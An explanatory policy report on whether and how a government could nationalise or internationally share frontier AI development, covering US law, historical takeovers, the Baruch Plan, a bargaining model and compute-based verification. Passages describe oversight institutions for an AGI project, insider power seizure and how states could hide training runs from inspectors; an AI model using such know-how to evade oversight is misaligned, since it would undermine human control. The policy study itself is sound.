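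If a government created a single project, it would have to replace the outside checks it had removed. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes institutions for this without taking a position on whether centralisation is wise. Congress would give a board of technical experts the legal power to approve or refuse the training of new models and any expansion of what models are allowed to do. Internal auditors would examine how the project managed its risks. A separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people responsible for reducing a danger would not also judge how large it was.

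Technical staff would report to the leadership at regular intervals, whenever a model showed one of a list of dangerous abilities, and whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms) grew by a set factor. In 2025 the companies' policies set that factor at 2 for OpenAI, 4 for Anthropic and 6 for Google DeepMind. If effective compute grew 64-fold, OpenAI would have to run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two.

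For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than one. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could have a representative argue their case anonymously, and the project would have to resolve the complaint. Both staff and leaders could call an emergency pause.

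Another division would track foreign AI projects and prepare for threats of attack, stolen weights or an attempt by insiders to seize power. Other staff would develop ways to verify an international agreement in case the government later wanted one. The board would also limit how much of the research AI systems could take over, with closer supervision as they sped it up.

Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leadership to stay willing to abandon the rush to AGI if the evidence shows that it can't be done safely. This may be the hardest condition to meet, because the government would have created the project in order to win. One proposed rule would help by requiring the project to present a safety case, a reasoned argument from evidence that the next step is safe, before it could continue past each formal checkpoint. This would put the burden of proof on officials who wanted to go on. But the rule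 would depend on a board that could say no to the president, who could probably dismiss its members after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

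## Could a government take over AI development and run it well?

To set up a national AI project, the US government would have to buy the leading companies, compel them to work for it, or build a competitor. Congress could authorise any of these, provided the government paid for any property it took. A president could do much less without Congress.

### Taking property and paying for it

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation for property it takes, which courts normally set at the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The taking must also be for "public use", but this condition is easy to meet. In 2005 the Supreme Court let a city in Connecticut take people's homes for a redevelopment plan that relied on private developers.

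The US Supreme Court has treated trade secrets as property since 1984, so the government would probably have to pay for a developer's model weights and training methods as well as its computers. In *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, Musser (2026) warns that forcing developers to disclose trade secrets to the public could also violate the Constitution. xAI has sued California over a law that makes developers publish general information about their training data.

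Taking over a company temporarily can also be expensive. The army took over a laundry in Omaha during the Second World War and wanted to pay rent for the plant alone. In 1949 the Supreme Court ruled that the government also owed the owners compensation for their lost customers. An AI company's customers could switch to a competitor within weeks, so even a short takeover might destroy much of the company's value, which the government would have to pay for.

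In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered the seizure of most US steel mills to prevent a strike, without authorisation from Congress. In *Youngstown*, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that neither the Constitution nor any law gave him that power. Lawfare's *The Legal Bases for Government Stakes in Private Firms* contrasts Truman's seizure with the government stakes Trump took in companies such as Intel, which the companies accepted. A president who tried to seize OpenAI's data centres without authorisation from Congress would face the same legal obstacle as Truman.

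Truman had a lawful alternative. The Defense Production Act (DPA) at the time let presidents requisition property, but his lawyers told the Court that the procedure was too slow for the emergency.

### What the Defense Production Act still allows

The US government can no longer requisition property under the Defense Production Act (DPA). Congress let four of the Act's seven original parts expire in 1953, including the requisition power, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense. It formally repealed that power in 2009, according to Press's *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes* (2026).

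The government can still issue priority orders. It may also be able to force a company to accept a contract, but officials have barely used this power since the Korean War. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, applies it to two demands that the Pentagon might have made in its dispute with Anthropic:

- Supplying Claude without the contractual limits on its use. The government could say this is the same product on different terms, while Anthropic could say it sells no such product to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks the law's broad wording slightly favours the government.
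- Retraining Claude to remove its own refusals. This looks much more like a new product, and the regulations normally let a company decline an order for something it does not supply. It might also violate the company's freedom of speech, if courts regard training as a kind of editing.

Even a successful order would not give the government the company's shares, its board or the right to decide what it trains next. An older law, the 1948 act that set up the military draft, goes further. It lets the president, in return for fair payment, take over and run a plant whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. Congress had factories and mines in mind, and it is very uncertain whether a court would apply the law to an AI developer.

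The DPA needs regular renewal, and it lapsed for some weeks in autumn 2025. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap funding bill, moved its expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The bill became law in September, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. In April, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would renew the act for five years but allow priority orders only in a declared emergency or disaster, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). Since presidents can declare emergencies themselves, the new condition might not restrain them much.

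The administration has found it easier to buy shares from willing sellers. By November 2026 it had stakes in 40 companies, according to *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State* (Klaassen, 2026). The legal basis for the Pentagon's purchases is weak. Press points out that the Defense Production Act does not mention shares, and that the White House asked Congress in 2025 for explicit authority to buy them and did not get it. Purchases above $50 million under the relevant section normally need an act of Congress. *'This pushes the boundaries'* (Mueller, 2026) reports on a legal opinion that sets out the administration's rationale for more than half a dozen of the deals.

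A company that has just received government money is unlikely to sue, so these purchases seldom reach a court. Press thinks a competitor could challenge one by arguing that the Pentagon cannot award contracts fairly when it owns part of a bidder. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubt that such sales are really voluntary, because the government also controls contracts, permits and antitrust cases. The government could not take over the whole AI industry this way, because the DPA's own fund can carry over at most $750 million a year, which would buy about 0.04% of Anthropic.

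### Can Congress collect a tax in shares?

Sanders's bill would avoid paying compensation by taxing companies in stock. In *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), the law professor Ilya Somin argues that this tax is really confiscation. He reasons that if Congress could take half a company this way, it could also take over a house and call the transfer a tax payable in land rights.

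*What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left*, an LPE Project article by the scholars who designed the tax, answers with a 1929 Supreme Court case. Maryland required oyster packers to hand over a tenth of their empty shells, and the Court allowed this as a tax paid in goods. But the Court revisited that case in 2015, when it ruled that the government had to compensate raisin growers for the part of their crop it required them to set aside, 47% in one year. It explained that Maryland's oysters had originally belonged to the state, whereas the raisins belonged to the growers.

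Sanders's legal case, like his moral one, may therefore depend on the premise that the public already owned the knowledge companies used to build AI. The 2015 decision does not settle the question, because the raisin programme was a marketing rule and not a tax, but it makes the oyster case much less helpful to him.

A separate objection concerns how Congress may tax property. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes to fall on each state in proportion to its population, and no tax on AI companies could work that way. West Virginia, for example, has no large AI company, but because it has about 0.5% of the country's people, it would have to provide about $35 billion of a $7 trillion fund. The U.S. Senate text calls the measure an excise tax on "systemically important AI activity" because excises are exempt from this rule. Opponents would reply that a levy of half a company's stock is a tax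 on owning the company, whatever Congress calls it.

Glogower (2024) argues that the Court should return to its earlier, narrow reading of the rule on direct taxes, because a broader reading protects the rich from taxation. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the Court upheld a one-time tax on American shareholders' undistributed foreign profits but did not decide whether Congress may tax wealth. The present Court seems more likely to strike down Sanders's tax than to uphold it. An ordinary tax on profits would face neither objection.

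### Three earlier takeovers

The United States has taken control of large private companies several times, on very different terms.

| | Railways, 1917–20 | Conrail, 1976–87 | AIG, 2008–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A 1916 law on transport in wartime | A 1973 act of Congress | An emergency loan from the Federal Reserve |
| What the owners received | Annual rent equal to their average operating income over three years, and their railways back afterwards | Compensation after years of litigation, including about $2.1 billion for the largest railway | About a fifth of the company, and no damages |
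| Financial result | The government lost more than $1 billion | The government spent about $7 billion and sold the company for about $1.9 billion | The government made about $23 billion |

Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917 because competing companies had let freight cars pile up near the eastern ports. Experienced railwaymen continued to run the trains, but a single administration relieved the congestion by sending traffic along the quickest route, whichever company owned the track. The takeover was expensive because wages rose faster than freight charges. The government also paid the companies rent based on their average earnings over the previous three years. That formula would not work for AI, because a company that had lost money for three years would receive nothing, even if investors valued it at a trillion dollars.

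Conrail combined several bankrupt railways in the Northeast, the largest of which was Penn Central. It lost a lot of money at first and began to make a profit in 1981, after Congress freed railways to set most of their own prices. Congress also let Conrail give up its commuter trains. Managers could succeed under public ownership once politicians stopped asking them to run services at a loss. Sanders's bill, by contrast, would give the state's directors five public goals to pursue.

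The insurer AIG was hours from bankruptcy in September 2008 when the Federal Reserve offered to lend it $85 billion in return for 79.9% of the company. Starr International, a large shareholder, sued for billions of dollars. In 2015 a judge agreed that the Federal Reserve had no legal power to demand the shares, but awarded Starr nothing, since its stock would have been worthless without the loan. An appeals court ruled in 2017 that Starr had no right to sue, because any claim belonged to AIG. The case supports Schneier and Sanders's view that a takeover after a crash would cost taxpayers much less than one today.

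### The cost of buying and running the companies

Anthropic was worth about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first trading day in November 2026, and OpenAI's latest reported valuation is $1.25 trillion. Compensating the owners of both companies would therefore cost about $3 trillion, 15 times what Congress spends on all research and development in a year. If the government borrowed the money at 4%, it would pay $120 billion a year in interest.

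The government would get two valuable companies for its money. But the price reflects expected sales to businesses and consumers, many of which a secret project would give up. The government could also buy the wrong companies. Huddleston and DeHaven recall that the press once wondered whether MySpace would ever lose its monopoly, and declared Yahoo the winner in internet search.

The $3 trillion would also not buy every frontier AI developer. The government would still have to deal with Meta, SpaceX and Google, whose AI business has no share price of its own. It could try to lower the price by threatening a takeover and waiting for investors to sell, but when setting compensation, courts normally ignore any fall in value caused by the planned takeover.

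In *Who should own AI?*, Khanna (2026) thinks the argument for state ownership applies at most to the developers of the most powerful models, since chipmakers and the thousands of companies that build applications pose much less danger. Leaving those companies private would make nationalisation cheaper, but the government would still have to pay them for chips and computing.

Those running costs may be harder to fund than the purchase. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported in October. That is nearly four times the federal research budget and about 80 times the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much of American university research. Some of that money is not for AI, and a national project would not need to match all of it, but the project would still need tens or hundreds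 of billions of dollars every year from a Congress that often fails to pass a budget on time.

*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates how large a government AI project could be. It assumes that the government would spend the same share of national output as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, about 0.8%, or $244 billion a year. By the end of 2027, this could pay for the equivalent of about 27 million H100 chips and a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, 10,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-4.

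Private spending has grown so quickly that $244 billion is now a third of what four companies plan to invest in a single year. A national project could still carry out a larger training run than any of them by using all its chips on one model. But it would have to buy or commandeer the chips, and the customers who now use them would lose access.

### Keeping the people

In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, the blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier company for several years, argues that a forced takeover could be self-defeating. Researchers could resign even if a court transferred the company's data centres to the government. Nobody has a reliable recipe for a leading model. Building one depends on many judgements about data, model design and failed experiments, and much of that knowledge exists only in particular people's heads. California does not enforce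 agreements that stop employees from joining competitors, and many of the best researchers are already rich enough to leave on principle.

In jhallard's imagined example, the government forces Anthropic to retrain a model without its refusals. Staff deliver it but take twice as long as usual, because they have stopped working late and now document everything to protect themselves. Three or four senior people leave within a month. Managers have to reorganise their teams, investors become nervous, and competitors hire more of the staff. The government ends up controlling a company that is no longer at the frontier.

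This is only a scenario, and a takeover that the staff supported might go much better. The physicists of the Manhattan Project accepted secrecy and military control because they feared a German bomb, and AI researchers might do the same if war with China seemed close. jhallard also expects researchers' bargaining power to decline as AI takes over more of their work. A government would find it hard to coerce a company that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers, but much easier to manage one with 15 executives and a lot of automated research.

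A government project would immediately struggle to match private pay. The main US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, while Meta has offered leading researchers packages worth tens of millions. High pay does not guarantee success, though, since Meta had still not caught up with the leading developers when jhallard wrote in 2026.

Congress can exempt a public body from the federal pay scale. The federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, sets its own salaries. In 2020 it was paying its chief executive about $8 million a year, which Donald Trump called ridiculous. Congress could give an AI project the same freedom, but hundreds of public employees earning far more than the president would attract constant political criticism.

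### How well state-owned companies perform

The economists William Megginson and Jeffry Netter reviewed the research on privatisation in *From State to Market* (2001) and concluded that private companies are generally more efficient and profitable than comparable state-owned ones. One study they covered followed 61 companies in 18 countries before and after privatisation. Average profit rose from 5.5% to 8% of sales, and most of the companies produced more per employee.

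Later reviews are more cautious. Estrin, Hanousek and colleagues (2009) found that in former communist countries, companies did much better under foreign owners, while the effect of private domestic owners varied a lot. In *From State to Market Revisited*, Mühlenkamp (2015) concluded that the evidence does not show private companies to be more efficient in general. Governments may also sell their most promising companies first, which would make privatisation look more effective than it is.

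Competition seems to matter at least as much as ownership. For decades, a large state-owned railway and a large private one competed for the same traffic in Canada. Caves and Christensen (1980) found no sign that the public railway was less efficient. For AI, this suggests that a public developer with private rivals might perform well, and that a government monopoly would lack the competition that did most to keep Canada's public railway efficient.

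Most of this research measures profit, output and productivity in industries such as steel, electricity and telephones. Those are poor measures for a project whose purpose is safety. If a public laboratory held back a profitable model for six months to test it, the delay would count as inefficiency in these studies. The research is more useful for predicting whether a state developer would keep up with its competitors. Khanna expects state-run laboratories to produce AI that is safer but less capable, which would be a worse result for people worried about China than for people worried about losing control of AI.

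### Apollo and ITER

Governments have managed huge technical projects both well and badly. In 1961 NASA's head told President Kennedy that landing people on the Moon would cost about $20 billion, and Kennedy set the end of the decade as the deadline. NASA met that deadline in July 1969, and the programme cost about $25 billion.

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France. Its seven members are the European Union, China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected to spend about €5 billion on construction and begin operating around 2016. By 2024 the expected cost had passed €20 billion, and the start of research had moved to 2034.

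The difference is largely due to who controlled the money. NASA paid its contractors in cash and could replace a manager or redesign a part on its own authority. ITER's members contribute mostly finished components, because each wants its own industry to learn how to build a fusion reactor. South Korea and Europe, for example, make different sections of the same steel chamber. After delivery, engineers found that some sections had edges too uneven to weld together as planned. ITER's central organisation could not simply cancel a contract and buy from another supplier.

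NASA also had far more money, at its peak over 4% of federal spending, and a rival that the public wanted to beat. Everyone would know whether it had succeeded. An AI project would have such a rival but no equally clear endpoint, since each more capable model could be a reason to build the next.

Apollo's deadline also contributed to a fatal accident. In January 1967, three astronauts died in a launch-pad fire, in a capsule full of flammable material and pure oxygen. NASA then spent about 20 months redesigning the capsule before the next crewed flight. It could stop because the danger had become obvious and nobody else was about to reach the Moon. In an AI project, the danger might not be obvious, and a rival might be close to the same goal.

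ITER suggests that a joint international project should not reward its members with guaranteed work. MacAskill's plan looks more like Apollo in this respect, because shareholders would contribute money and the project would hire an AI company.

### Owning the project and contracting out the work

Supporters of public ownership can reply that the state does not have to run what it owns. Private contractors and universities manage 16 of the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, and contractors employed about ten times as many people as NASA did at the peak of the Apollo programme. The government could own the data centres and model weights of a new AI project and hire Anthropic, OpenAI or Google to do the research.

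| Obstacle | Buying the companies | Owning a new project and hiring contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | About $3 trillion for Anthropic and OpenAI | None, if the companies agree to take part |
| Running costs | The government pays, with some help from sales | The government pays, plus the contractors' fees |
| Chips | The companies' contracts come with them | The government has to outbid private customers or use priority orders |
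| Public pay rules | Congress has to grant an exemption | Contractors set their own salaries |
| Staff who object | They can resign | They can resign or refuse the assignment |
| Private rivals | Fewer remain | All remain, unless Congress also restricts them |

Contracting thus removes the largest legal and financial obstacles to a takeover, along with the limits of the government pay scale. It does not stop private companies from building dangerous AI, because the contractor could use what it learned in its own products. A government that wanted to control all frontier AI development would still need a law restricting private development, and would probably have to pay some compensation.

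The government would also have to write good contracts. If it repaid all of a contractor's costs, the contractor would have little reason to save money, but a fixed price could encourage the same shortcuts as a private prison contract. Hiring more than one company helps. In 2014 NASA gave both Boeing and SpaceX fixed-price contracts to carry astronauts to the International Space Station. SpaceX first carried astronauts there in 2020. Boeing's capsule carried its first crew in 2024 and developed so many faults that NASA brought it back without them, but by then NASA could rely on SpaceX.

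NASA could judge its contractors' work because it employed thousands of engineers. An AI project would need public employees who understood frontier models well enough to tell a contractor that its safety tests were inadequate. It would have to recruit them from the same small group of people the contractors wanted to hire.

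## Would states agree to share control, and could they check compliance?

Even a government that could run an AI project well might refuse to share one with its rivals. It would have to give up the chance to be the sole owner of the most capable AI, and it would want proof that the others had done the same. The closest precedent is from 1946, when the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed international ownership of atomic energy.

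### The Baruch Plan

After the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946, the US State Department needed a proposal to put to it. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, led the work, and a group of consultants that included Robert Oppenheimer wrote the plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) recounts that the consultants thought inspections alone would fail, because inspectors would have to judge what each government meant to do with its uranium plants. If only an international body could own such plants, any national plant would be a violation, whatever its purpose.

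The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority with wide powers:

- It would own every mine, refinery and factory that produced material for atomic energy, including the American plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge.
- It would run its own reactors and laboratories, and study weapons as well as peaceful uses.
- It would supply countries with fuel for their power stations, which it would license and inspect. The consultants believed they could treat the fuel so that nobody could make a bomb from it, which turned out to be impossible.
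- It would spread its plants among several countries. If the authority collapsed and each country seized the plants on its territory, no country would gain much over the others. MacAskill's plan to keep half of a joint AI project's computers outside the United States has a similar purpose.

The United States would hand over its bombs last, and the report set no date for it to stop making them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the report relied on openness and cooperation rather than immediate punishment.

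President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" and rewrote parts of it. On 14 June 1946 he told the UN commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) quotes him. Under his version, no country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters, and violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack. The Soviet Union would have to start by opening its territory to a survey of its atomic resources. Private companies would do the mining and refining.

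Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months. Each would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. The United States would have given up its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

Baruch made the veto his main issue, but critics such as Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann thought it hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war without the Security Council's approval. The survey was a more serious obstacle. Henry Wallace, the US commerce secretary, pointed out that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages: the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium it had. Baruch wanted this information before the United States decided whether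 to continue negotiating. The survey could also have revealed targets for American bombers.

In December 1946 ten of the commission's twelve members voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet abstention amounted to a veto, because the plan could not work without the Soviet Union. The LessWrong post *you need to know about the baruch plan* describes how negotiations dragged on until the first Soviet atomic test in 1949. The UN dissolved the commission in 1952.

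Zaidi and Dafoe think the plan faced so many obstacles that better diplomacy would probably not have saved it. Stalin was already committed to building a bomb. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years, and believed the Soviet Union lacked the industry and good uranium to catch up quickly. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Some Americans later wanted to impose the plan by force. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed threatening to bomb the Soviet Union's atomic facilities unless it accepted the plan.

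The most lasting obstacle was that inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would have exposed the Soviet Union to attack. A joint AI project would have the same problem, because inspectors with access to a developer's code could steal it.

AI would be harder to share than atomic energy was in several ways. Private companies already sell it around the world, and no disaster has shown its dangers as plainly as Hiroshima did. A country with enough nuclear weapons to retaliate after any attack gains little from building more, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which better AI would stop bringing an advantage. However, today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and their interests conflict less.

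### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 is a more modest bargain, with no joint ownership. The five countries that had tested nuclear weapons by then could keep them, but promised to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members gave up the right to acquire them. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear power, provided they let in IAEA inspectors.

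The inspectors mostly do accounting. They weigh and sample nuclear material, compare it with the operator's records, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved it between visits. They aim to notice quickly if 8 kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly what a country would need for its first bomb. Finke observes that governments had never before voluntarily given an international body so much control, and thinks they accepted it because they considered the risk of nuclear war intolerable.

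John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. More than sixty years later, nine have them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and the UN still does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA regularly inspected its declared sites. The agency discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and then sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

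MacAskill's draft treaty combines the two approaches. It would put the most dangerous work under an international owner, as the Baruch Plan proposed, and outsiders would give up that work in exchange for benefits, as under the NPT.

But the NPT does not oblige the United States or China to open its weapons factories to inspectors. An AI agreement between them would have to limit the two strongest countries, so the arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union may be a better guide. In 1972 the two agreed to limit missile launchers, which each could count with its own satellites. They did not agree to inspections of their missile bases until 1987. This suggests that an AI agreement should start by limiting whatever each side can count without sending inspectors.

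### When joining beats going alone

A simple game with two governments shows what an agreement requires. Suppose each values sole control of the first superintelligence at 100, and a disaster or a rival's victory at 0. The chance of disaster is 40% if they race and 10% if they build it together. If the joint project avoids disaster, each government gets value in proportion to its share.

If the two are evenly matched, each has a 30% chance of winning a race safely, so racing is worth 30 to each. An equal share of the joint project is worth half of 90, or 45, so both should join.

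If one government is ahead, an equal partnership is unlikely, but an unequal one is still possible. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the races that did not end in disaster. Racing is then worth 54 to the leader and 6 to the follower. The leader would refuse an equal share, but both would gain from any split that gave the leader between 60% and 93%. With 70%, for example, the leader gets 63 and the follower 27.

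The follower also has to believe that the leader will honour the split after the project succeeds. But the follower's alternative is so poor that it should join if it sees more than a 22% chance of receiving its promised 27. The leader has less to gain from joining, so doubts about its partner matter more to its decision.

Suppose either member might secretly try to build superintelligence alone. If it succeeded undetected, it would get a prize worth 80 on average, allowing for a 20% risk of disaster, and its partner would get nothing. If inspectors caught it in time, the race would resume at the original odds. The table shows the estimated chance of a partner cheating above which a government would do better to race.

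| Chance that inspectors catch a cheat | Evenly matched governments | Leader with a 70% share |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36% | 16% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 90% | 83% | 63% |

Inspections also affect the partner's incentive to cheat. When two governments are evenly matched, each gains by cheating unless inspectors have at least a 70% chance of catching it. With weaker inspections, each government would have to trust the other to act against its own interest.

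All the gains in this example come from making disaster less likely. If the leader thought racing was no more dangerous than sharing, it would value racing at 81 and demand at least 90% of the project, which would leave the follower no better off than in a race. Most American officials in 1946 were likewise not very worried about an arms race. Similar doubt about the danger of racing could defeat a joint AI project, however good its voting rules.

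In Forethought's draft plan, MacAskill thinks American leaders are more likely to see AI as comparable to electricity or the internet than to expect a sudden leap to superintelligence. In that case, they would join an international project mainly to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure their supply of chips. If they did expect such a leap, they would accept much greater sacrifices.

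Other countries can also make going alone less attractive to the United States. They could withhold chipmaking machines, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project, as European countries did when they created Airbus to compete with Boeing. If the threat of losing chipmaking machines cut the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 75%, the smallest share it would accept would fall from 60% to 50%.

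### What inspectors can count

Inspectors would probably begin with chips. Few companies can make the most advanced ones, so governments could require each manufacturer to record every chip's serial number and buyer. Inspectors could then visit a data centre and compare its chips with the register. They would still have to find chips sold before the register began, smuggled chips and chips that a country made in secret.

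The next step is to look for undeclared data centres. Large ones need substations, cooling equipment and a lot of electricity, which satellites and grid records can reveal. The table gives rough figures for a 90-day training run on Nvidia's H100 chips. It assumes the chips achieve 40% of their top speed and each use 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling.

| Operations in the training run | H100 chips | Power |
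|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.45 megawatts |

The largest of these training runs would use nearly half the output of a big nuclear reactor, so a country could hardly hide it. A run of 10²⁶ operations would fit in an ordinary commercial data centre, and one of 10²⁴ would use about as much electricity as a few hundred homes. Newer chips need less power for the same work, and a developer could do the same run with a quarter of the chips by spreading it over a year.

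Inspectors would then have to find out what the declared chips are doing. A data centre that answers customers' questions looks much the same from outside as one that trains a new model. To help inspectors check, the developer could save copies of the model at intervals and keep a record of the training data. Inspectors could then repeat a few randomly chosen stages of the training and see whether they got the same results. But they would need access to the developer's data and methods, which could be stolen. Governments could reduce that risk by doing the checks on isolated computers inside the developer's building, though each side would then have to trust those computers.

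Inspectors cannot track better training methods by counting chips. A small experiment on permitted chips may be enough to discover one, and a chip register would show nothing unusual. Inspectors could also confirm that a developer had trained no new model and still miss a stolen copy of an old one.

### The 10²⁷ threshold

MacAskill's draft treaty sets the limit for training outside the joint project at 10²⁷ operations. Members that wanted to exceed it would need the project's approval and would have to accept checks to confirm that the model could not do much of the work of AI research. The project could change the limit as algorithms improved.

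Recent models suggest it would have to do so immediately. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. These included some that advanced the frontier. A company outside MacAskill's project could therefore have trained most of that year's Claude models legally, each with less than a tenth of the permitted computing.

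The statement does not cover every model. A reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong post, pointed out that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more than 10²⁶ operations. But backslashN called the news "really bad" for most proposed agreements that rely on checking compute, citing a plan to publish improved algorithms that assumed governments would monitor every group of chips large enough to exploit them.

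Anthropic supports a lower threshold for national regulation. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, according to the Chinese news site Ifeng (2026), and the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Using that figure in a treaty would bring far more developers under the rules, since 3,200 H100s could reach it in three months. Even the lower threshold might soon be too high. MIRI's draft treaty cites a rate of progress at which the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take fewer than 10²⁵ a little over two years later.

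This is a serious problem for any exclusive project, because the case for one depends on a long lead. If outsiders can approach the frontier with permitted training runs, the project might have no time to pause. To keep its monopoly, it would have to control much smaller groups of chips and probably research as well. A project that allowed competitors would not need such controls, but it could not count on a long lead either.

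Cheaper training also makes the allies' threat to build a rival more credible. One of the EU's planned "gigafactories", with 100,000 advanced chips, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about a month even if its chips were no better than H100s. To build a model like Claude, Europe would also need chips for experiments before the final training run and staff who know which methods work.

For the same reason, it might be better for an agreement to limit a developer's total computing rather than the size of any single run. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how a company divides its computing between uses, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well people oversee that AI. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal systems to check such figures.

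Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Developers would promise not to pass each level of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomes the idea but sees drawbacks. Pretraining loss does not measure the large improvements a developer can make in later stages of training. Satellites also cannot detect a model's loss, so states would have to let foreign inspectors much further into their laboratories than they would to have their chips counted.

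### Where diplomacy stands

The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but not about owning it together. They agreed to new safety talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026, where Anthropic's Mythos model was the main reason they discussed AI, according to The Cairo Review. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials say the talks could help Washington learn about China's progress and weaknesses. Stalin was suspicious of inspections because they could give the United States the same kind of information about the Soviet Union.

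China and the US held the first round of their dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) shows that the White House calls the technology "super intelligence" in its account of the agreement, while the Chinese government calls it AI. Negotiators who wanted to limit superintelligence in the usual sense would first have to agree on a definition.

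Before the next summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* reported that, days before the summit, neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

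Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026)). Bessent said afterwards that they also agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). That promise would be very hard to check, because a weapon can look the same whether or not a person approves each shot.

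China has also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, likely to be based in Shanghai, which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025. It would coordinate AI rules and help developing countries use AI. It would not own frontier developers or build a joint superintelligence, so it is much closer to an ordinary international agency than to the Atomic Development Authority.

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses the evidence on AI's risks and benefits but cannot tell governments what to do, and its mandate excludes military uses. Its work might help governments agree on how dangerous AI is, and in the joining game the level of danger determines whether they gain anything from sharing. A month later Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United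 States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies.

China is well behind in computing power. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. The estimate compares only two sites, and the gap between the countries' models is much smaller, about seven months according to an estimate cited by Finke.

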